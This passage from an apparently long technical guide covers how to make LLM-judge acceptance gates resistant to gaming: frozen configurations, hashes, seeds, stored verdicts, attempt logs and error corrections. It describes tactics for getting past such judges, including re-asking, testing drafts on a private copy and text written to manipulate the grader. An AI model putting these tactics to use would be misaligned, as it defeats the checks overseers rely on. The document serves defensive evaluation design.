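| Decoding settings | Temperature, length limit and the version of the provider's interface | Temperature 0, at most 500 tokens |
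| Output format | Fields and permitted values | Reason, score from 0 to 1, true or false |
| Parser | The code that reads the reply | Ignores text outside the record |
| Threshold | The score needed, and whether a "pass" is needed too | "Pass" and at least 0.8 |
| Errors and retries | What counts as an error, how many repeats, and what follows | One repeat after a network fault; an unreadable reply is a rejection |

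Even parts that look too minor to write down can matter a lot. In the experiments for *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 100 peer reviews as written by a person or by AI. The reviews were from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. It labelled none of them as AI when each request contained one review, but 13 when each contained ten. The output format matters too. In a pilot study, Ayyagari let Gemini 2.5 Pro give its verdicts in free text, and the parser failed on about 24% of the replies, so the main experiment forced each reply into a fixed format.

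### From draft to frozen version

The operator should develop the grader on one set of labelled examples and test it on another, and the gate should never judge either set. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), the researchers first scored a model's replies with a program that searched for fixed text patterns. They tried it on 32 difficult cases and made six corrections. The corrected program still got 20 of 32 new cases wrong, far above their preregistered 15% error limit, so they rejected it. They then wrote a rubric for an LLM judge and froze it before validation. The judge agreed with the labels on 62 of the 64 cases.

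Once the grader passes its test, the operator puts all the grader's files in one archive and computes the archive's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing a single comma produces a completely different hash. The operator publishes the hash or deposits it with someone independent who records the date. Anyone who later receives the archive can recompute the hash to check that the files have not changed.

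The gate then starts judging and stores the hash with each verdict. Any later change, even a spelling fix, creates a new version with its own number, hash and start date.

Software can enforce this order. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026), a study of how models write code, the experiment could not start until the researchers had signed the preregistration, the models matched a locked list and the tasks had passed a difficulty check. The researchers signed the plan at least 24 hours before the main run and also signed two amendments before the run. They acknowledge that outsiders can't verify the signature from the published material alone. Readers therefore have to trust the researchers' account of the timing. Depositing the plan with an independent registry would avoid this.

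A hash proves only that the files existed on a certain date, not that the gate used them. An auditor can check whether the gate used them by regrading a sample of stored outputs with the frozen files. A few verdicts will differ because graders vary from run to run, but many differences would suggest that the gate used another configuration.

Operators usually need several rounds to write a good prompt, which seems to conflict with fixing it in advance. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests that researchers register the work in stages, disclose the prompts they tried and abandoned, and label anything they added later as exploratory.

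### What freezing prevents

Suppose a bad output would reliably pass under 5 of the 720 graders that the operator in the earlier example could build. If the operator can keep trying graders after each rejection, they will eventually find one of the five. If they must choose a single grader before seeing the output, and the choice is unrelated to the output, the chance of picking one of the five is 5/720, or about 0.7%.

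The commitment therefore has to come before the output. Someone who already has the output can try it on all 720 graders in private, freeze one that passes it and publish the hash. A gate that receives new outputs every day avoids this problem, as long as the operator doesn't also write the outputs. The problem is harder to avoid in research on existing texts, because the texts and the models are available before the researcher commits to anything.

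Freezing does not stop an author from re-asking or redrawing until something passes. A frozen grader also keeps its mistakes. If the rubric does not check for invented refund policies, the gate will keep accepting them under the same hash.

### Evidence for preregistered configurations

*Large Language Model Hacking* recommends that researchers preregister their models, prompts and settings, but it did not test this. The 21 approaches it tested combined human labels with different sampling methods and statistical corrections. It found that, for the best models, searching through many configurations more than doubled the rate of false positives. Preregistering one configuration could prevent that increase, but not the false positives that a single configuration produces.

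*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* tests a form of preregistration for cases where the texts already exist. The researcher fixes the whole procedure and precise criteria for which future models are eligible, then runs the analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. The researcher can't tune the prompt to that model because it doesn't exist yet when the procedure is fixed.

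The test used 20 models from four companies and 11 configurations, including a leading prompt, a high temperature and ten items per request. In one task, the models looked for AI-written text in the 100 old peer reviews, which contained none. In the other, they read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day should have been lower about half the time. The researchers counted a configuration as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

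In the first task, 17 of 23 hacks failed on the next model, and in the second, 32 of 44 did, so the protocol would have blocked just under three quarters in each. The researchers then preregistered their own experiment on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and 6 of the 7 configurations that had hacked the previous model failed on it. With only seven cases, the 95% interval for the protocol's success rate would run from about 49% to 97%, assuming the cases were independent.

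A hack could also fail to recur because successful hacks are rare. In the diary task, 44 of the 184 usable results (24%) reached the threshold, and configurations that reached it on one model reached it again on the next 27% of the time. Knowing that a configuration had worked before was therefore almost no help, which is the protocol's aim. In the review task, only 12% of usable results reached the threshold, but 26% of the earlier hacks worked again, so a search on current models still gave some advantage.

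Most of the hacks were also small. Only two of the 44 in the diary task reached 59%, the level needed for statistical significance with 100 pairs, so the test provides little evidence about larger effects. However, the protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks when the researchers simulated a cheat who picked the most promising configuration. It also did not noticeably reduce detection of real effects. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

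Waiting for a new model without committing would not work, since four of the six models released after the preregistration could still be hacked by at least one configuration. Someone could also get around the protocol by registering several hacks privately and revealing only one that works. If each hack has an independent 27% chance of working on the next model, registering five gives about an 80% chance that at least one works. Registries try to prevent this: AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate registrations, and the Open Science Framework makes registrations public after a set period. The operator of a gate can publish a numbered list of every hash, so that a missing version is obvious.

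### Changing models behind a fixed name

Freezing the model name doesn't always freeze the model, because some names are aliases that the provider can point to a different model. For example, Google pointed its alias for the latest Gemini Flash model to Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May.

Even a model name with a version number can later point to a different model. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026. On 8 October, it began sending requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a gate that still requested 3.7 would keep running with a different grader. On Google Cloud, by contrast, a request for a retired model typically returns an error, according to Google's *model versions*. The error stops the gate, but it also alerts the operator. If the reply includes the model's version, the gate's software should compare it with the frozen version and stop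 if they differ.

Dated versions are safer than aliases, but providers eventually withdraw them too. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, the two models in Yagubyan's experiments, on 14 January 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it announced this shutdown only three months ahead. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice and acknowledges in *Model deprecations* that researchers lose access to models they need for comparative studies. Ayyagari had to drop a planned comparison of two Gemini versions because the older one became unavailable during the study.

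Providers can also remove settings and tools. Anthropic dropped the temperature setting from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, and requests that include the setting now return an error. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end date for stored prompts and for the graders in its evaluation service. Operators should keep their own copies of everything in the frozen configuration. Those who need the same model for years can download an open one and hash its files, although Zhu and Zhang's results show that its verdicts may still vary with server load.

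When a provider announces that it will retire a model, the operator should run the old and new models on the same labelled examples while both are available. Changing the model creates a new version of the gate even if the prompt stays the same, so acceptance rates from before and after the change may not be comparable.

A provider can also change the service without changing its name or reported version. Zhu and Zhang found that rankings varied about as much within a day as between days, so one changed verdict is weak evidence that the service has changed. The operator can regularly re-run a fixed set of outputs and look for more disagreement than usual. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends deciding in advance what to do when the provider, model or version changes, including when to pause the work, diagnose the change and rescore the items.

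### Correcting a faulty rubric midway

If a frozen rubric turns out to be wrong, the operator should correct it, open a new version and re-grade every output, including those already accepted. The new verdicts should replace the old ones.

Re-grading only the rejections makes the gate more lenient even if the new rubric is just as strict. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 300 of them bad, the grader accepts 630 good outputs and 30 bad ones. Suppose the new rubric has the same error rates, but its errors are independent of the old one's. If the operator re-grades only the 340 rejections, the grader accepts another 63 good outputs and 27 bad ones. Bad acceptances rise from 30 to 57, or from 4.5% to 7.6% of all accepted outputs. If the operator re-grades all 1,000 and uses only the new verdicts, the gate again accepts about 30 bad outputs.

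Some accepted outputs may already be in use when the operator re-grades them. If one fails under the new version, the operator may be unable to recall it but can still tell the people who rely on it.

Even with re-grading everything, an operator could keep opening new versions until a favoured output passes. But re-grading makes this more laborious and easier to notice, since each version can also change the verdicts on many other outputs.

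### Secret and rotating prompts

When the prompt is fixed, authors who know it and can use the same model can build a copy of the gate, test hundreds of drafts privately and submit only the one that passes most reliably. A limit on attempts would not stop them, because the operator sees only one successful attempt.

They can also write text aimed at the grader. In *How to Trick Your AI TA* (Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues, 2025), such text raised the average marks that all six language models gave to incorrect student programs under a fixed rubric. Operators can add protections when they discover a trick, as *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) did after preliminary experiments produced outputs that tried to manipulate the judge. Under a frozen configuration, however, each new protection requires a new version and a full re-grade.

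Keeping the prompt secret makes both kinds of preparation harder, but authors then can't check whether the grading was fair, and the operator can change the prompt without anyone noticing. Secrecy also tends to weaken over time, because authors learn something about the prompt from every verdict, especially one that comes with reasons. Honest authors need to know the criteria, so the operator should publish them even if the prompt's exact wording and the graded examples stay secret.

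Another option is to rotate between several prompts or models, so that an author can't prepare for a specific one. The results for the next-LLM protocol give this some support, since most hacks tuned to one model failed on another. However, those hacks changed the configuration rather than the output. Rotation also makes verdicts harder to compare, because two equally good outputs may get opposite results under different prompts.

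If the gate uses a new prompt for each retry, the author gets a reworded query without having to write one. Suppose an output always passes under one of five prompts and always fails under the other four. If the gate picks a prompt at random for each attempt, the output has a 20% chance of passing on the first attempt and a 67% chance of passing within five. If the gate picks a prompt once per task and keeps it for every attempt, the chance stays at 20%. The choice should depend on the task and not on the text of the output, because otherwise the author could get a new prompt by adding a comma.

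### A committed but undisclosed prompt

An operator can commit to a prompt without revealing it, so that authors can't study it in advance. Before judging starts, the operator adds a long random string to the archive containing the prompt and publishes a hash of the whole archive. After judging ends, the operator releases the archive, including the random string. Anyone can then check it against the published hash to confirm that the operator didn't change the prompt after seeing the authors' work.

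A 256-bit random string makes it impractical for an author to find the configuration by trying every possibility. Without it, if the operator had used one of 720 likely configurations, the author could hash all 720 and see which one matched.

The same method works for rotating prompts if the archive contains every prompt and the rule that assigns prompts to tasks. The operator should publish one hash for each round of judging and later reveal the archive behind every hash. An operator who is allowed to publish several hashes and reveal only one archive can still choose the prompt after seeing the outputs.

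Once the prompt is public, the next round needs a new one, and the operator has to grade some of the same outputs with both prompts to keep the rounds comparable. Until the release, authors who suspect a mistake can't inspect the prompt, but an independent auditor can hold a copy and re-run a sample of verdicts, preferably before the provider retires the model.

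## Fixed seeds and stored verdicts

Even with a frozen configuration, the grader can make new random draws on each attempt, so an author who resubmits the same output can get a different verdict. The operator can fix the seed so that every attempt repeats the same draws, or store the first verdict and return it whenever the same output is submitted again.

### What a seed fixes

Suppose a grader's reply is a single token and the probability of "pass" is 40%. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and writes "pass" if the number is below 0.4. If a seed gives a draw of 0.35, the output passes every time the software uses that seed.

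The model recomputes the 40% probability of a pass for each request, and rounding can shift it slightly even when the seed is fixed. If the probability falls to 39.9%, a draw of 0.35 still gives a pass, but a draw of 0.3995 changes from a pass to a fail. Batch size is one cause of these shifts. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change a model's responses, so an operator who moves to new machines may get different verdicts with the same seed.

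Rounding is more likely to change a longer reply, because every token needs its own draw. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran requests on the open model Llama 3.1 8B one at a time and then alongside other traffic. The two replies to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but had almost nothing in common after the first difference.

A grader that writes only its verdict gives more repeatable verdicts than one that reasons at length first. Microsoft similarly warns customers using OpenAI's models on Azure that raising the limit on reply length generally makes responses less repeatable, even with a seed. But a grader may judge less accurately if it doesn't write out its reasoning, so the operator should test both versions on labelled examples.

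### Seed and temperature settings in late 2026

OpenAI introduced its seed setting in November 2023, and its *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) promised only "(mostly) consistent outputs". In late 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion* still lists the setting but marks it as deprecated, which usually means that developers should stop relying on it. OpenAI says it makes its best effort to repeat results but does not guarantee them. It has also deprecated the system fingerprint, a code in each reply that helped developers notice changes to the service. According to an answer in *Seed parameter use in 4.1 (and reasoning models too?)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the seed works only in the Chat Completions interface. OpenAI now recommends another interface, Responses, for new projects.

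Only some OpenAI models accept a temperature. According to LiteLLM, a program that forwards requests to many providers, OpenAI rejects requests that include one for GPT-6 Astra. A user's table in the forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* lists GPT-5.2 as accepting a temperature when its reasoning is off. OpenAI doesn't let users turn off reasoning in the newer GPT-6.1 Sol.

Tamba reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support the temperature setting, so operators can't set it to 0 to make those graders more consistent. If a request to Opus 4.7 still includes the setting, OpenRouter, another forwarding service, ignores it. Amazon's Bedrock platform returns an error, as staff of the programming tool Cursor confirmed in *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*.

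For a gate, it is safer for the service to return an error than to ignore the temperature setting. If the service ignores it, the operator's records will show a temperature of 0 while the grader samples at random. The operator can look for this by sending the grader a few borderline outputs 20 times each.

Some older models still accept a temperature. Anthropic's *Release notes* from November 2026 mention requests that set one for Claude Sonnet 4.6, presumably through a version of the interface that predates October's change. Operators also have less control over how long newer models reason. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that users can reduce the model's thinking but can't turn it off, so a grader built on Opus 5.5 may write many tokens before its verdict.

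### Deterministic inference on the operator's own server

An operator who runs an open model can control the arithmetic as well as the random draws. Inference (running a trained model to produce replies) is deterministic if the same request and settings always give the same reply.

The main method comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). The lab asked the open model Qwen3 235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

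The lab then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in a fixed order, and all 1,000 replies were identical. This made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running models, adopted these kernels. In 50 trials per test, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced only one. The deterministic mode took 34% longer on average with the two faster of its three attention methods. It did not yet support mixture-of-experts models, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

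SGLang also changed how it uses the seed, because the standard sampling function can give a request different draws when the batch changes. For each possible token *i*, it now computes a number *u*ᵢ between 0 and 1 from the seed by a fixed rule. It then picks the token with the highest value of *z*ᵢ/*T* − ln(−ln *u*ᵢ), where *z*ᵢ is the model's score (logit) for the token and *T* is the temperature. This method always picks the same token for the same seed and input, while still picking each token with its usual probability over many seeds.

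Gond and colleagues measured in more detail how much SGLang's deterministic mode slows a server. Output per second fell by 24% to 36% on large sets of requests. In another test, only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable reply, but all 11 had to use the slower kernels, and the server's speed fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

The LLM-42 system first generates tokens with the normal, fast kernels. It then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size, so the rounding in this second calculation is the same on every run. If a token differs, the system keeps everything before it, replaces it with the recomputed token and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction. In the test with 11 requests, the server produced 911 tokens per second because only one request needed checking. LLM-42 would suit a company whose grader shares a server with other work.

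Other systems keep the standard kernels but fix the batch size. *CoRun* (2026) fills empty places in the batch with padding, after finding that batch-invariant matrix multiplication could be up to 36.2 times slower than the standard kind. *BlockLock* (2026) uses a batch with 256 places, which wastes computing power when few requests are running. *Vosti* (2026) proves, under stated assumptions, that a request's result doesn't depend on the batch. It also reports that SGLang, vLLM (a similar program) and the Chinese company DeepSeek have brought related deterministic modes into production.

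The developers of these methods got the perfect results in their own tests, which covered a few models and prompts. When Zhu and Zhang tested a server with batch-invariant kernels, some rankings still changed, especially under load. Before relying on a fixed seed, an operator should therefore send the same few hundred grading requests at quiet and busy times and compare the verdicts.

### A lucky verdict made permanent

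In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the grader passes each of the 300 bad ones 10% of the time, so it accepts 30 of them on the first attempt. With up to twenty attempts and new draws each time, it accepts about 264. If every attempt reuses the first draws, the number stays at 30 however many attempts there are.

But those 30 bad outputs now pass every time, so rechecking them with the same seed will reveal no problem. A check with a different seed would reject about 27 of them. The fixed seed also makes the rejection of 70 good outputs permanent, although most of them would pass with new draws. Their authors need another way to appeal, such as human review.

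Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, call this problem "fixed randomness". In one test, three models each chose the best of five answers to a set of reasoning questions. The researchers repeated this 100 times at a temperature of 0.25, changing only the seed. Agreement between the three models ranged from 0.167 to 1.00. Half of the results lay between 0.395 and 0.469, so most seeds told a similar story, but someone who could choose the seed could have reported perfect agreement. (Some researchers average over several seeds instead, as Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, did with three.)

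Searching for a favourable seed is just as effective as re-asking, because each new seed gives new draws. The seed therefore belongs in the frozen configuration, and the operator has to choose it before seeing any outputs. To show that the choice was fair, the operator could announce that the seed will be the winning numbers of a particular future lottery draw.

### Public, derived and secret seeds

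The operator can use one public seed for every submission, derive a seed from the text of each submission, or keep the seed secret until grading ends. If inference is deterministic, an author who resubmits the same text gets the same verdict each time under all three designs. The designs differ when the author makes a trivial edit or has a private copy of the grader.

| Design | After a trivial edit | With a private copy of the grader |
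|---|---|---|
| One public seed | Same draws | The author can find a version that is certain to pass |
| Seed from a hash of the submission | New draws | The author can find a version that is certain to pass |
| Secret seed, with fixed draws for each task | Same draws | The author can estimate pass rates but can't predict the verdict |

If the verdict is a single token, using one public seed gives every output the same random draw, and the gate accepts every output whose pass rate is above that draw. With a draw of 0.05, all 300 bad outputs in the example would pass. With a draw of 0.5, none would, and the gate would behave as it does at temperature 0, accepting whatever the grader is more likely to pass than fail. The expected false acceptance rate is still 10% if the operator picks the seed at random, but with any particular seed the gate accepts either all of these bad outputs or none.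 The seed's effect varies more from output to output if the grader writes a reason first, because different outputs lead to different reasons.

Reusing the draw makes trivial edits much less useful. Suppose an author makes twenty slightly different versions of a bad output, with pass rates between 8% and 12%. With a new draw for each version, the chance that at least one passes is about 88%. With the same draw for all of them, at least one passes only if the draw is below the highest pass rate, so the chance is at most 12%.

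A real correction still has a good chance of passing. If the first version had a 10% pass rate and failed, the draw must have been at least 0.1. A correction that raises the pass rate to 90% passes if the same draw is below 0.9, which has a probability of 0.8/0.9, or 89%. This protection is much weaker for graders that write a reason before the verdict, because a small edit can change one early token in the reason, and the rest may then diverge as if the draws were new.

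The larger danger is that an author can test drafts on a private copy of the grader. Without a fixed seed, a bad draft that passes once in private may still have only a 10% chance of passing at the real gate. If the seed is public and the author's machine reproduces the gate's arithmetic, a draft that passes in private is certain to pass at the gate. If each edited version has an independent 10% chance of passing, an author who tries 22 versions has a 90% chance of finding one that passes.

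The gate can use a hash of the submitted text as the seed. Different outputs then get unrelated draws, so a single unlucky seed can't let in all the bad outputs. The operator also can't choose a favourable seed for a particular output. But any edit gives the author new draws, so twenty trivial edits give the author as many chances as asking twenty times. Because the rule for computing the seed is public, an author with a private copy of the gate can try those edits without submitting any of them.

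To keep the seed secret, the operator can commit to a long random number before grading starts and reveal it afterwards, as with an undisclosed prompt. For each submission, the software hashes this number together with the task number and uses the result as the seed. Every version of an answer to the same task then gets the same random draws, which differ between tasks.

An author with a private copy of the grader can still estimate each draft's pass rate and submit the best one. Secrecy only prevents them from finding a draft that has a low pass rate but happens to pass on the gate's random draws. As with a prompt, the operator needs a new secret for each round.

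After the disclosure, an auditor can recompute every seed and verdict. On the operator's own server, with deterministic inference and the same hardware, the verdicts should match. On a commercial service, some will differ even if the operator was honest. Of the three designs, the secret seed offers the best protection against private searches but requires the most work.

### Storing the first verdict

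A simpler solution is to grade each output once and keep the result. When an output arrives, the gate computes a hash of the task, the output and the grader's configuration, and looks for it in a table. If the hash is there, the gate returns the stored verdict without calling the grader. If not, it sends the output to the grader and stores the verdict before showing it to the author.

Storing verdicts works with any model, including those without a seed or temperature setting, and needs no special kernels. It also avoids grading the same output twice. Like a fixed seed, it makes a lucky first verdict permanent. But an auditor who reruns the grader gets a new sample, which may expose a lucky pass, whereas rerunning it with the original seed would reproduce the pass.

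An outsider can't tell whether a stored verdict was the first one, because an operator could grade an output ten times, save the only pass and delete the rest. With a committed seed and deterministic inference, the outsider can recompute the verdict without trusting the operator's records. A gate can use stored verdicts for everyday repeats and the seed for audits.

Several small mistakes can reopen the way to re-asking:

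- If the hash includes the author's name, a second account gets a second verdict.
- If the gate stores only passes, every rejected output gets a new trial.
- If the table deletes old entries, an author can wait and submit again.
- If an author sends twenty copies at once, the gate may grade them all before it stores the first verdict. The software should mark an output as pending as soon as the first copy arrives and make the others wait.

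A provider's prompt cache cannot replace this table. OpenAI's cache, for example, keeps the processed beginning of a request so that later requests with the same beginning run faster and cost less, but the model still writes a new reply each time, and the verdict may change.

### Recognising near-duplicates

The table matches only exact copies, so an extra space is enough to get a new verdict. This can happen by accident, for example when a program writes the current time into each file it produces.

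The gate can remove such differences before it computes the hash, for example by deleting timestamps and extra spaces and converting capital letters to lowercase. The right rules depend on the kind of output. In Python, the spaces at the start of a line can change what a program does. Deleting punctuation would turn a delivery time of 1.5 days into 15. If the rules remove too much, a wrong answer may get the pass stored for a right one.

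Comparing short sequences of words can catch larger edits. A 100-word answer contains 98 three-word sequences, and changing one word in the middle changes three of them. If no sequence occurs twice, the two versions share 95 of 101 distinct sequences, an overlap of 94%. The gate could treat anything above 90% as a near-duplicate.

However, changing a single word can also correct an answer. If the support answer tells customers to look for the cancellation button under "billing" when it is under "settings", replacing that word makes the answer correct. The overlap is again 94%. A gate that returned the old verdict would reject the correct answer because an earlier version was wrong.

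Lowering the limit would block more honest revisions and still miss many deliberate changes. An author who replaces every third word leaves no three-word sequence intact, so the overlap falls to zero even though two thirds of the words are unchanged. A language model can easily write such a paraphrase.

An embedding model, which converts texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, may match the paraphrase to the original. But it may also produce similar lists for "you can cancel at any time" and "you can't cancel at any time". The operator could use another language model to check whether two versions differ in substance, but its output may also vary between attempts, and the author could keep editing until a version is classified as new.

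A less risky policy is to return the stored verdict only for exact copies and copies with harmless differences in formatting. The gate can grade a near-duplicate afresh but count it as another attempt at the same task. If the similarity test is wrong, an honest author then loses one attempt instead of being stuck with the verdict on an earlier version. The operator can keep one count of attempts per task, however much the text changes, so that a paraphrase doesn't reset it. The operator then has to define the tasks, because an author who can open a new task for the same work also gets a new count.

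## Logs of rejected attempts and corrections for their number

An acceptance is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts were made. Suppose again that a grader passes 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones, and that its verdicts are independent. If an output passes on its only attempt, the odds that it is good rise by a factor of nine. If the author could ask twenty times and reports only that the output passed, the odds rise by a factor of 1.14, because a good output is almost certain to pass at least once in twenty attempts and a bad one has an 88% chance of doing so. If a reader can see that the other nineteen verdicts were rejections, the output is almost certainly bad.

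The final "pass" looks the same in all three cases, so a reader needs a log of every attempt, including rejections and errors, to tell them apart.

### What to record

| Field | What it holds | What a reader can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Submission hash | A fingerprint of the exact output | Whether two attempts used the same output |
| Parent submission | The hash of the draft that this one revises | Whether a new draft continues an earlier series |
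| Configuration version | The number and hash of the frozen grader | Whether the operator changed the grader between attempts |
| Seed | The number behind the random draws, if the service accepts one | Whether a repeat got new draws |
| Raw output | The grader's full reply | Whether the parser read it correctly |
| Verdict | Pass, fail or a score | How many attempts ended in rejection |
| Error | A timeout, refusal or unreadable reply | Whether errors are common for one kind of output |
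| Time | When the attempt started and ended | The order of events |
| Requester | The person or program that asked | Who kept trying |

Here is an invented log for the support answer about cancelling a subscription, with shortened hashes and replies.

| No. | Time | Requester | Submission | Parent | Grader | Seed | Reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02 | Author | 4c1e | – | v3 | 11 | No confirmation step | Fail |
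| 2 | 09:03 | Author | 4c1e | – | v3 | 12 | No confirmation step | Fail |
| 3 | 09:05 | Author | 4c1e | – | v3 | 13 | – | Timeout |
| 4 | 09:11 | Author | 9b07 | 4c1e | v3 | 14 | No confirmation step | Fail |
| 5 | 09:40 | Operator | 9b07 | 4c1e | v4 | 15 | Covers the main steps | Pass |

The full log shows five attempts on one task, though the last line alone would suggest that the answer passed at once. The author submitted the first draft three times with different seeds, so each reply was a new draw. The second draft failed for the same reason as the first, so the revision probably didn't fix the fault. The operator then changed the grader and resubmitted the second draft, and the new reply leaves out the confirmation step.

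From the log, a reader knows to check how v4 differs from v3 and whether the operator re-graded other answers under v4. The log doesn't prove bad intent, because the company may have removed the confirmation step from its website that morning.

### Dividing the permitted error among attempts

If the gate allows *n* attempts, the operator can keep the total probability of a false acceptance at or below α by keeping the false acceptance rate of each attempt at or below α/*n*. This rule, the Bonferroni correction, works even if the verdicts depend on one another. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities, which here is at most *n* × α/*n* = α.

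If the verdicts are independent, the operator can solve 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ = α for the rate per attempt, *a*, which gives *a* = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/*n*). With α = 10% and five attempts, dividing α by *n* gives 2% per attempt, and this formula gives 2.1%. The gain is so small that there is little reason to assume independence. Both rates are averages over bad outputs, so a few borderline outputs may still be likely to pass within five attempts.

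A stricter gate also rejects more good work. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, around an average of 6.3 for bad outputs and 7.5 for good ones. To cut the false acceptance rate on each attempt from 10% to 2%, the operator has to raise the threshold from 6.94 to 7.33, which lowers a good output's chance of passing on one attempt from 87% to 64%. Authors who submit only once face this stricter threshold even though they never use the extra attempts. The operator can reject fewer of their good outputs by allowing a false acceptance rate of 6% on the first attempt and 1% on each of the other four, which still adds up to 10%. A good output then passes on the first attempt 80% of the time.

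The operator also needs evidence that the grader meets the lower rate. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) measured a false acceptance rate of 10% for an LLM judge. It calculates that to show a rate of 5% or less, a judge must reject failing work on about 59 separate tasks without accepting any, and that showing 2% takes about 149. Repeated runs of one task don't count as separate evidence, because a judge's mistakes tend to recur. All four of this judge's false acceptances came from a single task, so the upper limit on its rate is near 37%. Counting the runs separately would have put that limit at 20%.

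### Counting rewordings and new drafts

The count of attempts has to include reworded prompts and redrawn outputs, since each gives bad work another chance to pass. Suppose a bad draft has a 2% chance of passing on each attempt, and the limit is five attempts, but the count restarts for each combination of draft and wording. Five drafts under four wordings then get 100 attempts. If all the drafts are bad and the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 87%.

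Drafts scored with the gate's grader before submission also count as attempts. A program that scores eight drafts and submits only the best has made eight attempts, even if the log contains only one submission.

Counting attempts correctly isn't enough if authors learn from their rejections. The α/*n* rule requires a false acceptance rate of at most α/*n* on every attempt, including those written in response to earlier verdicts. An author who has read four explanations from the grader may know which phrases make acceptance more likely, so a fifth draft that is no better could pass far more than 2% of the time. The operator probably measured the 2% rate on outputs whose authors had never seen the grader's replies.

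In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call this problem adaptive dependence. They study AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep those that do better on a fixed set of test tasks. After many rounds, a change may look good only because it suits those particular tasks. Ordinary corrections for the number of tests assume that the candidates were chosen without using the test tasks, which is no longer true after the first result comes back.

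### When nobody knows how many attempts there will be

If *n* is unknown, the operator can give attempt number *t* a share of 1/[*t*(*t* + 1)] of the total α. These shares (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to *t*/(*t* + 1) after *t* attempts, so the total stays below α however long the series lasts. With α = 10%, the permitted rate is 5% on the first attempt, 1.7% on the second, 0.33% on the fifth and 0.09% on the tenth. In the example with normally distributed scores, a good output would pass on its tenth attempt only about 24% of the time.

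Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, uses these shares and adds a correction for adaptive dependence. The system that proposes changes sees no scores and learns only which change, if any, the gate accepted. If the gate has accepted *p* changes before round *t*, with *K* candidates per round, there are C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*ᵖ possible histories, where C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose the *p* successful rounds. REUSE divides the permitted error among these histories because each could have led to different candidates. With one candidate per round and α = 10%, the permitted rate in round five after one acceptance is about 0.014%, compared with 0.33% without this correction.

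In the REUSE experiment, a language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classified forest cover, over 30 runs of 200 rounds each. With 2,000 test examples, a gate that kept whichever change scored highest made 75 false promotions, nearly a fifth of the changes it accepted. REUSE made none, and the programs improved by about seven percentage points under both gates. A Bonferroni gate, which divided the permitted error equally among the 1,600 possible comparisons, also made no false promotions, but its programs improved by only 2.35 points. The experiment shows that REUSE can be safe without being too strict, but not that its extra correction was necessary. It also measured accuracy against known labels, so it didn't test an LLM grader.

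Other methods let a gate check the growing evidence about one candidate any number of times. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes a gate that runs the current and proposed systems on the same problems and ignores those where both succeed or both fail. The gate starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 each time only the proposed system succeeds, and halves it each time only the current one does. It accepts the proposed system when the stake reaches 20, for example after eight straight wins from the start. If the proposed system is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The false acceptance rate for that candidate is therefore at most 5%, whenever the gate stops.

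This calculation includes failures, which someone who re-asks until the first pass would leave out. But the guarantee covers only one candidate, so if an author submits 100 useless ones, the gate may accept five on average. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) therefore gives each round its own error level out of an overall budget. A candidate with a level of 2% would need a stake of 50.

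*You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026), a study of robot control, simulated a gate that checked the results after every 100 trials, up to 1,200, and could accept at any check. With an ordinary test, the gate accepted a robot policy that was not an improvement 16.1% of the time, about three times the intended rate. Two tests designed for repeated checks kept this rate below 1%. When the policy was better by eight percentage points, they detected the improvement 61% and 86% of the time.

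These tests need new evidence at each check, such as results on new problems. Twenty verdicts from one grader on the same output mostly repeat the same judgement, so a stake that grew with each pass could reach 20 on a bad output that the grader tends to accept.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

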